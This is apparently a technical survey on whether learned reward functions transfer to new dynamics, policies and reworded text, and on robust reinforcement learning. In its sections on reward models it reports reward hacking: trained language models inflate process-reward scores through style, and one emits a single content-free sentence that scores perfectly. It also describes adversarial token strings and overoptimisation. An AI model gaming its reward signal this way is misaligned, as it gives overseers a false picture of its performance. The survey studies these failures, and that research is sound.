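The reception desk example shows how the two results fit together. Suppose the first receptionist in the second building signs 51% of the time and the second 49%. The bonus and penalty now average 0.51x − 0.49x, or 0.02x. If taking the parcel to its recipient is truly better by 1 point, the hidden reward reverses that preference only when x is above 50, five times the value of a delivery. The impossibility theorems put no limit on x, so there is always an x large enough. If the engineer limits hidden rewards to between −10 and 10, the average can move by at most 0.2, and the robot makes a wrong choice only where the options were nearly equal. The simulation lemma limits the damage from a single step in the same way.

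The example still works when rewards depend only on states and actions, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, even though that restriction rules out redistribution. Suppose the state records who signed, with +x in one of the two resulting states and −x in the other. This is potential shaping with the old averages, and it produces the same shift of 0.02x, apart from one step of discounting. The limit D makes the guarantee possible.

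The two sides also agree about exact transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved earlier that a reward learned from one expert cannot transfer exactly to every environment in a neighbourhood of the original, however small, unless the engineer narrows the class of possible rewards. Their later theorem allows some regret. The impossibility theorem instead uses a distance that compares only the directions of the two rewards, not their sizes, so an arbitrarily large hidden reward can outweigh the part that the expert's behaviour determined.

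The positive result also requires a noisy expert. The gap in long-run value between actions can be inferred from how often such an expert picks each one, much as with annotators' choices in the Bradley-Terry model, but not from a flawless expert's choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult without this noise, and their bounds get worse as the expert becomes more consistent. If the expert departs from the assumed model, the regret bound gains an extra term that more demonstrations do not reduce.

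Limiting the size of rewards is reasonable for a receptionist's task, but less so for tasks where accidents can happen. Suppose an expert avoids a corridor where one trip in 1,000 knocks somebody over, and people value that outcome at −1,000. The average reward from the accident risk is −1 per trip, so a reward function that gives −1 for every trip and nothing for the accident fits the expert's behaviour equally well. In a building where the accident happens on three trips in 1,000, the true average is −3, but the inferred reward is still −1, even though the accident probability has risen by only 0.002. Ruling out rewards as large as 1,000 would exclude the true reward function, while allowing them gives a much weaker guarantee. Small changes in dynamics are therefore most likely to make an inferred reward inaccurate where rare outcomes matter a great deal.

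In practice, many learning algorithms favor simple rewards among those that fit, and a simple reward is unlikely to include a large bonus for one receptionist and an equal penalty for the other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for this bias. If the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm favors simple rewards, the inference only needs to be reliable among simple rewards. However, simplicity gives the wrong answer in the corridor, where a flat penalty is simpler than a rare disaster.

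### Experts in more than one environment

For larger changes, the best-supported remedy is to observe experts who share the same reward but act in different environments. Behaviour in each environment cannot distinguish between rewards whose difference lies in a subspace specific to that environment. Rewards that fit the behaviour in both environments can differ only where the two subspaces overlap, so a second environment can remove most of the ambiguity.

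Constants always remain, since they belong to every shaping subspace. Rolland and colleagues gave a test in 2022 for whether anything else does. Write E for the matrix that copies each state's potential to all its actions, and P⁰ and P¹ for the two transition matrices. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when

rank[E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2 × states − 1

If the engineer knows both experts' policies exactly, a reward that passes this test transfers to any dynamics on the same states and actions. It also transfers to any other discount factor, because a constant affects all policies equally.

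The rank condition either holds or fails, but with finite data, barely meeting it gives little assurance that the inferred reward will stay valid under new dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour demonstrate this with an example that has two states, two actions and γ = 0.9. The expert receives a reward of 1 per step in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero.

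Suppose the engineer recovers the exact opposite of the expert's reward. This reward explains the first expert's behaviour perfectly, because actions have no effect in that environment, and it explains the second expert's with an error proportional to β. With a realistic number of demonstrations, the engineer may not detect the mistake. In a third environment, where actions determine the next state, a policy optimised for the opposite reward has a regret of about 4.81, where the total reward is at most 10.

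The example also shows that a large change in dynamics can matter little. The first two environments have very different transition probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, but their shaping subspaces nearly coincide. A change matters when it alters the consequences of one action relative to another. A change that affects all actions alike can be large without making the inferred reward invalid, and for the same reason the engineer learns nothing new from it.

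Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with θ₂, the second principal angle between the two experts' environments. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, then in any environment with the same states and actions

regret ≤ ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

The rank condition holds exactly when θ₂ > 0. When θ₂ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound. This angle harms transfer from a single expert, but it helps when a second expert demonstrates the task under the other dynamics.

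Researchers tested how well inferred rewards transfer to new dynamics on a 6-by-6 grid with wind. One expert worked in a north wind and the other in an east wind, and the wind pushed the agent one extra square with a probability of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. They collected between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert, then optimised policies for the inferred reward in two new settings. One had a full south wind, and the other had no wind but rotated controls, so that, for example, "right" moved the agent down. Stronger wind increased the angle between the experts' environments, and the inferred rewards transferred better to both new settings, most clearly to the one with rotated controls. Even on this small grid, the method needed a great many demonstrations, because with too few it fitted noise in the data.

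### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Demonstrations are hard to collect, while changing the friction in a simulator or moving a few boxes in a laboratory is easy. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learning algorithm choose the environment for each demonstration. It first uses all the available environments in turn, and once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it picks the environment that would add the most information about what is still uncertain. It measures information by how much the expert's best policy would change if the reward changed. If the policy would not change at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment can help.

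After the initial phase, the worst regret across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, and this rate does not depend on the number of environments. For an environment outside the set, regret has a second part that further demonstrations cannot reduce. This part comes from aspects of the reward that have no effect in any available environment, and its bound grows with the square of the largest reward the engineer allows.

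The experiments used random decision processes with 20 states and five actions. The algorithms learned from 100 demonstrations in a training set of ten environments, and the researchers tested them on 1,000 unseen environments. The training environments differed from each other to a similar degree in one kind of training set and unevenly in another. The table gives the worst regret over the unseen environments, multiplied by 100.

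| Method | Similar degree of difference | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from actively chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward from all environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Seeing several environments made the largest difference in the first column, and choosing them well mattered more in the second. The last two rows bear on the dispute over whether rewards or policies hold up better when the environment changes. When the data came from a single environment, copying the expert's policy and using it unchanged worked better in unseen environments than inferring a reward and optimising a new policy for it. Russell's argument that the reward, rather than the policy, carries over holds here only when the reward is inferred from several environments.

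Another experiment used 100 mazes with the same three goals. Active choice without the initial phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The algorithm often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares within reach are equally good.

These experts were all simulated, with a known level of randomness. Villin and colleagues study only small environments and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Their theorems also assume a fixed list of states and actions, so they cover a blocked corridor or a rearranged floor but not a new tool, which adds actions no expert has used. A newly opened room falls under the irreducible part of the bound if no training environment gave access to it.

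### What economists can predict from past choices

Economists faced the same ambiguity before machine learning researchers did. A dynamic discrete choice model describes people or firms who repeatedly choose among a few options, such as a farmer who decides each year whether to plant crops. Random shocks to the payoffs make the choices noisy. The economist estimates the payoffs from past choices and uses them to predict behaviour under a new policy. Economists call this predicted behaviour a counterfactual, and they say it is identified if every payoff function that fits the data leads to the same prediction.

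With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 payoffs to estimate, but the choice probabilities supply only 300 independent numbers. That leaves 100 degrees of freedom, one for each state's potential in the shaping function. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which predictions stay the same whatever values those potentials take.

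| Change | Is the new behaviour identified? |
|---|---|
| Adding known amounts to payoffs | Yes |
| Removing an action, with the effects of the others unchanged | Yes |
| Adding an action | Only if its payoffs and effects are suitable mixtures of existing ones |
| Multiplying the payoffs of different actions by different factors | No |
| Changing the transition probabilities or discount factor | Only under a restrictive condition |

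The condition in the last row concerns the matrices

A_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, F_a contains the transition probabilities under action a, and J is any fixed reference action. Behaviour is identified only if these matrices are the same before and after the change. This is equivalent to the shaping subspace not tilting at all, so that every principal angle is zero.

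The second row is a reason not to divide changes simply into small and structural ones. A parcel robot that loses its lift pass has fewer actions, which is a structural change. But if its other actions work as before, a reward inferred from a noisy expert's policy still gives the right re-optimised policy, because the potentials cancel along every remaining path. There is no such exact guarantee for a 1% shift in the transition probabilities, even though that change is small.

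Assumptions about the form of the payoffs can allow more predictions to stay valid under new dynamics. Suppose a firm's profit depends on demand in a known way, and the firm has no influence on demand. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the data then identify how the firm would respond if demand became more volatile, even though the added volatility changes the transition probabilities. If the assumed form is wrong, the prediction may be wrong too.

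Kalouptsidi and colleagues also show that the ambiguity matters with real data. An earlier model of American farmland had set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero, because the data on land use could not determine them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated those costs from land prices instead and rejected the assumption that they were zero. The two versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause.

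When the data do not settle a prediction, economists can still calculate the range of answers consistent with the data. This range narrows as they add assumptions. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop methods for finding such ranges and apply them to firms' decisions to export.

Predictions are harder still when several decision-makers respond to one another. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), even the effect of adding known amounts to payoffs, which is identified for a single decision-maker, is not identified in a dynamic game. Each player's best response depends on the others' choices much as it depends on transition probabilities, so changing payoffs also changes the dynamics each player faces. A delivery robot faces a similar problem if people change their routes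 to avoid it.

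## Tests of learned rewards on new bodies, new policies and reworded text

The transfer theorems assume a complete list of states and actions. Engineers cannot write such a list for a walking robot, whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so they use neural networks for both the reward and the policy. The evidence on these systems comes from experiments, most of which share one design. Researchers infer a reward, freeze it, and train a new policy on it, either in a robot with a different body or simply from scratch. They then score that policy by the true reward, which they know because they wrote it. With language models, researchers often skip the retraining and check whether rewording a text changes its score under the learned reward.

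### A moved wall and two weak legs

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed two tests that later researchers have reused many times. Their method, AIRL, trains two networks against each other. A discriminator estimates whether a step came from the expert or from the policy in training, and the policy learns to produce steps that the discriminator attributes to the expert. The discriminator has the form

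D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g + γh(s′) − h(s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The two h terms are potential shaping. They are there to absorb any shaping, so that g, the part the engineer keeps as the reward, can be free of it. In one version g depends only on the state, and in the other it depends on the state and the action.

In the first test, the agent is a point that has to reach a goal in a small maze. It must go round a wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. Only AIRL's state-only reward produced policies that reached the goal consistently. The state-action reward led the agent back to the old route, which the wall now blocked.

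The second test uses the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot that learns to run forward. The researchers then shrink and disable two of its legs. Arnob (2020) reports in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the disabled joints have a gear ratio of 1 instead of 150, so the same command produces 1/150 of the torque.

| Reused on the disabled ant | Average score over five runs |
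|---|---|
| True reward, new policy | 315.5 |
| State-only AIRL reward, new policy | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from an older adversarial method, new policy | −43.4 |
| State-action reward from the older method, new policy | −44.8 |
| Policy copied from the expert, unchanged | −58.8 |

With the state-only AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. It reached only 41% of the score achieved with the true reward. *f-IRL* (2020) reports similar scores of 141.1 and 145.5 for two other methods with state-only rewards, so adversarial training is not essential. A state-only reward is not enough by itself, because the older method had performed poorly even on the undamaged ant.

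The copied policy ran almost perfectly on four legs but could not move forward on two, because its old gait did not work on the new body. In this test, the reward carried over better than the policy, as Stuart Russell had argued it would.

### Why a state-only reward carried over

A reward that depends on the action can contain potential shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), calculated from the old dynamics. After the wall moves, this reward still encourages the agent to head for places it can no longer reach by the old route.

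A state-only reward rules this out if every action has a deterministic result. The reward is the same for every action in state s, so any shaping hidden in it must be too. If one action leads to x and another to y, then γΦ(x) − Φ(s) must equal γΦ(y) − Φ(s), so Φ(x) = Φ(y). Fu and colleagues require a chain of such pairs to connect all the states. The potential is then equal everywhere, the shaping only adds a constant, and the reward gives the right policy under any dynamics.

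They also state the theorem for random dynamics, but it fails there. The first environment in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state example is a counterexample. Each state can lead to either state, so the condition holds, yet the opposite of the expert's reward fits the behaviour perfectly. With random dynamics, only the average potential of the next state has to be the same for every action.

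Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also find the original condition unsatisfactory, because it is restrictive and hard to check. They replace it with

rank(P − I) = states − 1

where P is the transition matrix under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. The two-state example satisfies this condition as well, so it cannot be sufficient. They also prove that large random transition matrices almost always meet it, even with a few obstacles. But in most of such a matrix any state can follow any other in one step, which is not true of a maze or a walking robot.

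A reward that depends only on state cannot penalise effort, or distinguish a gentle handover from a rough one if both end with the parcel in the recipient's hands. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,840 in the unchanged environment when the reward could depend on actions, and 892 when it could not.

### The same change with different algorithms

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues are more convincing than their theorem. They tested five transfers: three between mazes, one to the disabled ant, and one to an ant with legs twice as long. They also compared PPO, which learns only from the current policy's recent experience, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience from earlier policies. When they inferred the reward with PPO and trained the new policy with SAC, the results came close to those of the true reward in all five cases. Rewards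 inferred with SAC transferred poorly.

This may explain why others struggled to reproduce AIRL. The version in *f-IRL* used SAC, and even after extensive tuning, its return on the ordinary four-legged ant was 0.00 of the expert's. Arnob also used SAC, and Zhang and colleagues list that work among the studies with poor transfer. Whether a reward transfers to the disabled ant therefore depends on the algorithms used as well as on the change to the ant's legs.

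In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) inferred rewards for four simulated robots, then trained new policies with only gravity changed, using 20 values from about half to nearly twice the Earth's. After each update, they checked whether the inferred reward and the true reward ranked the old and updated policies in the same order. For AIRL's state-only reward, the rankings matched between 29% and 61% of the time, depending on the robot, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

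The paper's own method, DARL, agreed between 91% and 94% of the time, and policies trained on it did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. DARL lets the reward depend on actions but removes information that would help predict the next state. Without that step, the half-cheetah's reward still worked under normal gravity, but a new policy trained on it learned nothing once gravity changed.

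*ConTraIRL* (2026) tests a harder case, in which the dynamics and the goal change together and the learned reward must work for combinations of the two that the full demonstrations never covered. The learner does receive a few expert states from each new combination, so the transfer is not zero-shot.

### A new policy in an unchanged environment

AIRL's poor agreement had another cause besides gravity. Luo and colleagues also took the discriminators from a half-cheetah run of a related imitation method and applied them in the original environment. The final discriminator gave higher rewards to poor running than to good running. By then it was being trained only against a skilled policy, and it could no longer identify an unskilled one. A new policy starts out unskilled, so this reward gives it the wrong training signal from the start. DARL averages the discriminators saved throughout training,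 because the early ones can still detect an unskilled policy's mistakes.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a similar failure with rewards learned from comparisons. Researchers usually report the performance of the sampler, the policy that trains alongside the reward model and supplies the behaviour for comparison. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new policy, which they call the relearner, from scratch with the same algorithm and environment.

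An experiment on the half-cheetah varied the sampler's total training from one million to eight million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Each setting had ten runs, with five relearners trained on each reward model. Training the sampler for longer made it better but made the relearners worse. This is probably because a well-trained sampler spends most of its time running well, so annotators see few examples of bad running or of the stages in between. The reward model then gives poor guidance in the region where a new policy begins.

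A second experiment shows the mechanism in an environment with an inside room and an outside room joined by a doorway. The agent earns reward for staying inside. The sampler rarely goes outside, so the data hardly constrain the reward there, and the network sometimes assigns high values to outside states. Some relearners found these states and earned almost no true reward, while others did much better than their samplers. With the average of five reward networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, because the networks rarely overrated the same states.

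These tasks are simple, and the training-time effect did not appear in the two-room environment. Relearning can also succeed. In *f-IRL*, new policies trained on rewards inferred from a single demonstration reached 82% to 102% of the expert's return on four robots. But good behaviour from the sampler is weak evidence that a reward model can train another policy, even in the same environment. For the parcel company, replacing the robot's policy with a fresh one is therefore itself a change to test.

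### Edits that should leave the ranking alone

A reward model for a chat assistant scores text, so researchers can test it by rewriting the text in ways that should not affect which of two responses is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to the examples in RewardBench, an earlier benchmark. The edits range from paraphrases and typing errors to a "# bad" comment after every line of correct code. All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy, and on some edits they fell below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

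They also trained two reward models, one in the standard way and one to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Standard model, original text | Standard model, edited text | Paraphrase-trained model, edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

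Paraphrase training helped with edits it had not covered, except in the safety category, where the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate on edited text than the standard model. The training also lowered accuracy on the original text in all four categories, by 1.7 to 5.7 points.

Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's score by 4.9 to 11.8 points. Changing the answer format in mathematics problems caused a larger drop. In every mathematics example in RewardBench, the better response puts its final answer in a box and the worse one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a leading model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. This small edit reverses the correlation between format and correctness, so it is a structural change, like moving the robot to a building where the carpeted corridors are the crowded ones.

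Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of edit. They measured how far a model's confidence in the better response fell, rather than counting reversed rankings. Their effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls, so it indicates how consistent the fall is, not how many points of confidence the model lost. The table shows the results for nine of the edits on chat examples.

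| Edit | Models with a statistically significant fall, out of 26 | Largest effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Response translated into another language | 22 | 0.74 |
| Synonyms in the response | 20 | 0.45 |
| Irrelevant web link in the prompt | 13 | 0.53 |
| Irrelevant username in the prompt | 12 | 0.51 |
| Typing errors in the prompt | 11 | 0.39 |
| Response restructured with headings and lists | 9 | 0.91 |
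| Longer response | 4 | 0.77 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation in the prompt | 3 | 0.25 |
| Quotation marks and other emphasis in the prompt | 2 | 0.31 |

The number of characters an edit changes is a poor predictor of its effect. A random username changes fewer characters than a longer response, but it disturbed three times as many models.

Zang and colleagues found reward models fairly robust on mathematics and code, whereas the largest losses in *reWordBench* were on reasoning. Differences in the edits probably explain much of this gap. Ordinary rewording leaves a correct calculation recognisable, while swapped answer formats and misleading code comments target shortcuts that a model may use instead of checking the calculation.

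They also tested whether these weaknesses affect training. They chose five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones, and used each to train two language models, one on ordinary text and one on text with the edits. GPT-5 then compared the two. The language model trained on edited text won less often when the reward model had a higher risk score, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Choosing models from the two extremes tends to inflate such a correlation, so the link across all 26 reward models is probably weaker.

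### Low average error and high regret

A benchmark measures a learned reward's errors on a fixed set of texts, but an optimiser searches for whatever text scores highest, including text that rarely appears in the benchmark.

Suppose an assistant's ordinary responses have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores all of them perfectly. One response in 10,000 is worthless, but the reward model gives it 10. The average error is 10/10,000, or 0.001, which would look excellent in any test. The assistant then writes n responses to each prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score.

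| Number of responses n | Average score of the chosen response | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 6.69 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

Choosing among more responses helps at first because the reward model picks out the good ones. Beyond some point, the assistant is likely to have produced the worthless response at least once, and the reward model always chooses it when it appears. The score keeps rising while the true value falls to zero. Regret is then almost 1, a thousand times the average error.

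Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the original curves of this kind in 2023 and called the decline overoptimisation. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) report that larger reward models delay the decline but do not prevent it.

In general, if the average error is ε, the error on a response that makes up a share p of the test data can be as large as ε/p. For p = 0.0001 and ε = 0.001, that is 10. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 on this response would require an average error below 0.00001. If a response never occurs in the data, the average error places no limit on the error for that response. The simulation lemma avoids this problem by requiring a limit on the reward error in every state, but a test on sampled data cannot establish that limit.

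In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that, for a given data distribution, a sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But they also proved that for any fixed level of error, however low, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model with that error to permit high regret.

They also showed that penalties for moving away from the original policy do not remove the problem. In the example, the usual KL penalty makes each response's probability proportional to its original probability times exp(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 1, the worthless response rises from 0.01% of the output to 56%, and the average true value falls from 0.50 to about 0.26. With β = 2, it makes up only 1.1%, but the stronger penalty also suppresses most of the improvement, and the average true value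 rises no higher than 0.54.

Whether a learned reward is valid therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the environment. Raising n from 100 to 10,000 does not change the users, the prompts or the reward model, but it changes which responses the reward model must judge correctly. An engineer who lists only changes to the environment would miss this.

### Training against models that grade reasoning

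Tiwari and colleagues tested the same reward models under conditions ranging from harmless edits to full optimisation. They studied process reward models, which grade each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, from two open families for mathematics, Skywork and Qwen.

The 7-billion-parameter versions were very stable under edits that preserve meaning. Rephrasing, shortening, lengthening and reordering changed the average score by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were less reliable at detecting real errors. Changing the numbers in the question but keeping the old solution lowered Qwen's average score by 0.85 but Skywork's by only 0.45. Inserting an unfounded assumption into the reasoning lowered Qwen's by 0.78 and Skywork's by 0.15.

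They then trained a small language model on competition problems, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the score climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. A language model this small rarely solves such problems anyway, so the low accuracy is less striking than how far the score rose despite it.

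To find out what the language model had learned, they rephrased its solutions to a new set of problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, so about 43% of the gain came from style. Random rephrasing had barely affected the larger Skywork model's scores. The difference in model size may explain part of the contrast, but training also steers the language model toward wordings that a reward model overrates, and random edits seldom produce those wordings.

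Training against Qwen, which identifies the first wrong step and scores a solution by its worst step, failed in another way. Within 100 training steps, the language model was answering every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". That sentence contains no mathematical error, so it scored 1.0 even though accuracy had fallen to zero.

Qwen had seemed the safer choice in another test, in which the researchers searched for token strings that raise the score of a flawed solution. A 100-token string raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924 on problems not used in the search. The same method failed against Qwen, whose score fell from 0.287 to 0.245. The search could only add text to a flawed solution, where the wrong step still lowered the score, whereas a policy trained with reinforcement learning could leave out the solution altogether.

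## What robust reinforcement learning guarantees and what it leaves out

An optimiser exploits errors in its model of the reward or the dynamics. Robust reinforcement learning guards against errors in the dynamics but assumes the reward is correct. Engineers specify the set of dynamics they consider possible, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across that set.

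### The best worst case

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed the theory at about the same time. For each state s and action a, a robust MDP has not one distribution over next states but an uncertainty set 𝒫(s, a), which contains every distribution that the engineers think possible. A policy's robust value is its lowest return under any dynamics in the set, as if an opponent saw the policy and then picked the dynamics that hurt it most. The best achievable values satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

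V(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The ordinary Bellman equation is the same equation without the minimum. An algorithm can solve the robust version by starting from any values and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, since each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. For well-chosen sets, this takes only slightly more computation than ordinary planning.

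The operator chooses between the fast machine, which earns 1 per step until it breaks, and the sturdy one, which earns 0.91 per step forever. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the operator estimates that the fast machine breaks with probability 0.0005 per step. The opponent always picks the highest breakage probability in the uncertainty set.

| Break probabilities in the set | Worst case for the fast machine | Sturdy machine | Robust choice |
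|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 only | 95.3 | 91 | Fast |
| 0.0003 to 0.0007 | 93.5 | 91 | Fast |
| 0 to 0.0015 | 87.1 | 91 | Sturdy |

With the widest set, the operator gives up 4.3 points if the estimate was right, and gains 3.9 if the true probability is 0.0015.

The simulation lemma limits both amounts. Suppose every distribution in the set lies within a total variation of ε from the estimate, and let D be the largest change in any policy's value that such a shift can cause. An ordinary plan's worst case is then at most D below its value under the estimated dynamics. The robust plan's worst case is at least as good, so when the estimate is right, its value is at most D below the ordinary plan's. Its worst case can also be at most D better than the ordinary plan's. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, D is about 9 points out of 100. Robust planning therefore makes little difference when the set is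 small and the horizon short. If the set contains every possible distribution, the opponent can send the robot to the worst state whatever it does, so planning ahead achieves nothing.

### Why each state and action has its own set

In the robust Bellman equation, the opponent chooses transition probabilities separately for each state and action. Researchers call an uncertainty set rectangular if it allows these separate choices. Iyengar describes rectangularity as a kind of independence assumption and shows that the equation gives the true worst case only if the set is rectangular.

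Real uncertainty often lacks this independence. Suppose the parcel robot can reach an office by driving up a ramp and then sliding down a chute, and one unknown friction value governs both. On slippery surfaces the ramp takes 20 seconds and the chute 5. On rough surfaces the ramp takes 10 and the chute 15. The trip takes 25 seconds either way, but a rectangular set lets the opponent combine a slippery ramp with a rough chute, an impossible case that takes 35. If the lift always takes 30 seconds, the robust robot takes the lift to avoid that case, and every trip is five seconds longer than it needs to be.

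The opponent may also choose new dynamics at every visit to a state. Iyengar proves that this freedom does no additional harm to a policy that always acts the same way in the same state. If the dynamics are unknown but constant, such a policy is not the best response, because a robot could learn how slippery the floor is and adjust.

### Where the set comes from

Researchers often build the set from data. Suppose a robot slipped on 50 of 1,000 logged moves. Iyengar's method includes every slip rate whose KL divergence from the observed 5% is below a threshold, chosen so that the set contains the true rate with, say, 95% confidence. The resulting range is about 3.7% to 6.4%. With 100,000 moves and the same observed rate, it narrows to between 4.9% and 5.1%.

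This range describes what the engineers do not know about the first building. If the slip rate in the second building is 8%, collecting more data in the first narrows the range and leaves the robot less prepared for the second. For the range to cover a deployment change, someone has to judge how different the next environment could be.

KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction determines whether an uncertainty set allows for events that never occurred in the data. Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* describes sets that use either direction. If the set limits the divergence of the candidate distribution from the observed one, every candidate gives an unseen event zero probability. If it limits the divergence of the observed distribution from the candidate, an unseen event can have a positive probability, up to 0.19% at the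 threshold used for the 1,000 moves. A robot that has never knocked anyone over would therefore plan for that accident only with the second kind of set.

Some algorithms require the list of possible outcomes to be correct. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) presents methods that can solve problems with a million states in under a minute, including problems about long-run averages. Most of the methods that certify the answer's accuracy assume that engineers know which states can follow each action and are uncertain only about the probabilities. This excludes uncertainty about whether a machine never breaks or breaks once in a million steps, which is the case where long-run averages jump.

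The guarantee can hold for large changes as well as small ones. A locked door is a structural change, but engineers who think a door might be locked can include that possibility, and the policy will then allow for it. For some structural changes, then, whether anyone anticipated them matters more than how large they are. But the sets only describe transitions for listed states and actions. If the second building has a new room or the robot gets a new arm, the engineers have to extend the original robust MDP and plan again.

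### Robust planning with a wrong reward

The worst case is measured by the reward that the engineers supplied. Suppose, as before, that the inferred reward leaves out the sturdy machine's noise. An ordinary planner with the estimate of 0.0005 chooses the fast machine, whose true value is at least 87 anywhere in the widest set. A robust planner with that set chooses the sturdy machine, whose true value is 50. The guarantee of 91 still holds under the inferred reward, but protecting against uncertain dynamics has led the planner to choose the machine whose value that reward overstates.

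One remedy is to plan over a set of plausible rewards. In one example, reward A counts only output, reward B counts both output and noise, and the break probability is 0.001.

| | Fast machine | Sturdy machine |
|---|---|---|
| Value under reward A | 90.99 | 91 |
| Value under reward B | 90.99 | 50 |
| Largest regret under either reward | 0.01 | 40.99 |

The fast machine has the better worst case.

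Comparing worst-case values is unreliable, however, because behaviour and comparisons do not reveal the absolute level of a reward. Adding 0.5 per step to reward B leaves the preferences it implies unchanged but raises its two values to 140.99 and 100. The lowest value is then 90.99 for the fast machine and 91 for the sturdy one, so the planner switches to the sturdy machine. Regret avoids this problem because it is a difference between two values, so the added constant cancels. Regret still depends on the scale of each reward, so the engineers have to decide how many units of output a quiet room is worth.

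If the set contains the true reward on the right scale, the largest regret across the set is a guaranteed limit on what people can lose. Choosing the set is difficult. Including every reward that fits the demonstrations may permit unlimited regret under new dynamics, while limiting the size of rewards may exclude those that reflect how bad rare disasters are. The set will also omit reward B if nobody thought of noise.

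### Learning from an expert who faced different dynamics

The mismatch can also arise earlier, when the expert demonstrates the task in one environment and the system infers the reward in another. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that knows how often the expert visited each state but does not know the expert's dynamics. The standard method finds a policy that visits each state in the learner's environment as often as the expert did in theirs. If several policies match the expert this way, it picks the most random one.

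Matching how often the expert reaches each state can make the learner copy the expert's accidents. In an example from the paper, an expert chooses between two actions. The first leads to a state that earns 1 per step forever, but sometimes fails and leads to a bad state that earns −1 per step. The second always leads to the bad state. Suppose the first action fails 10% of the time for the expert and never for the learner. The expert always chooses the first action but still ends up in the bad state in 10% of runs. To match that rate, the learner has to choose the second action 10% of the time, which lowers its value from 99 to 79.2 at γ = 0.99.

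Viano and colleagues train the learner with an opponent that takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst available move. If this probability is 10%, the opponent's moves account for all the expert's failures, so the learner's own policy always takes the first action and the loss disappears.

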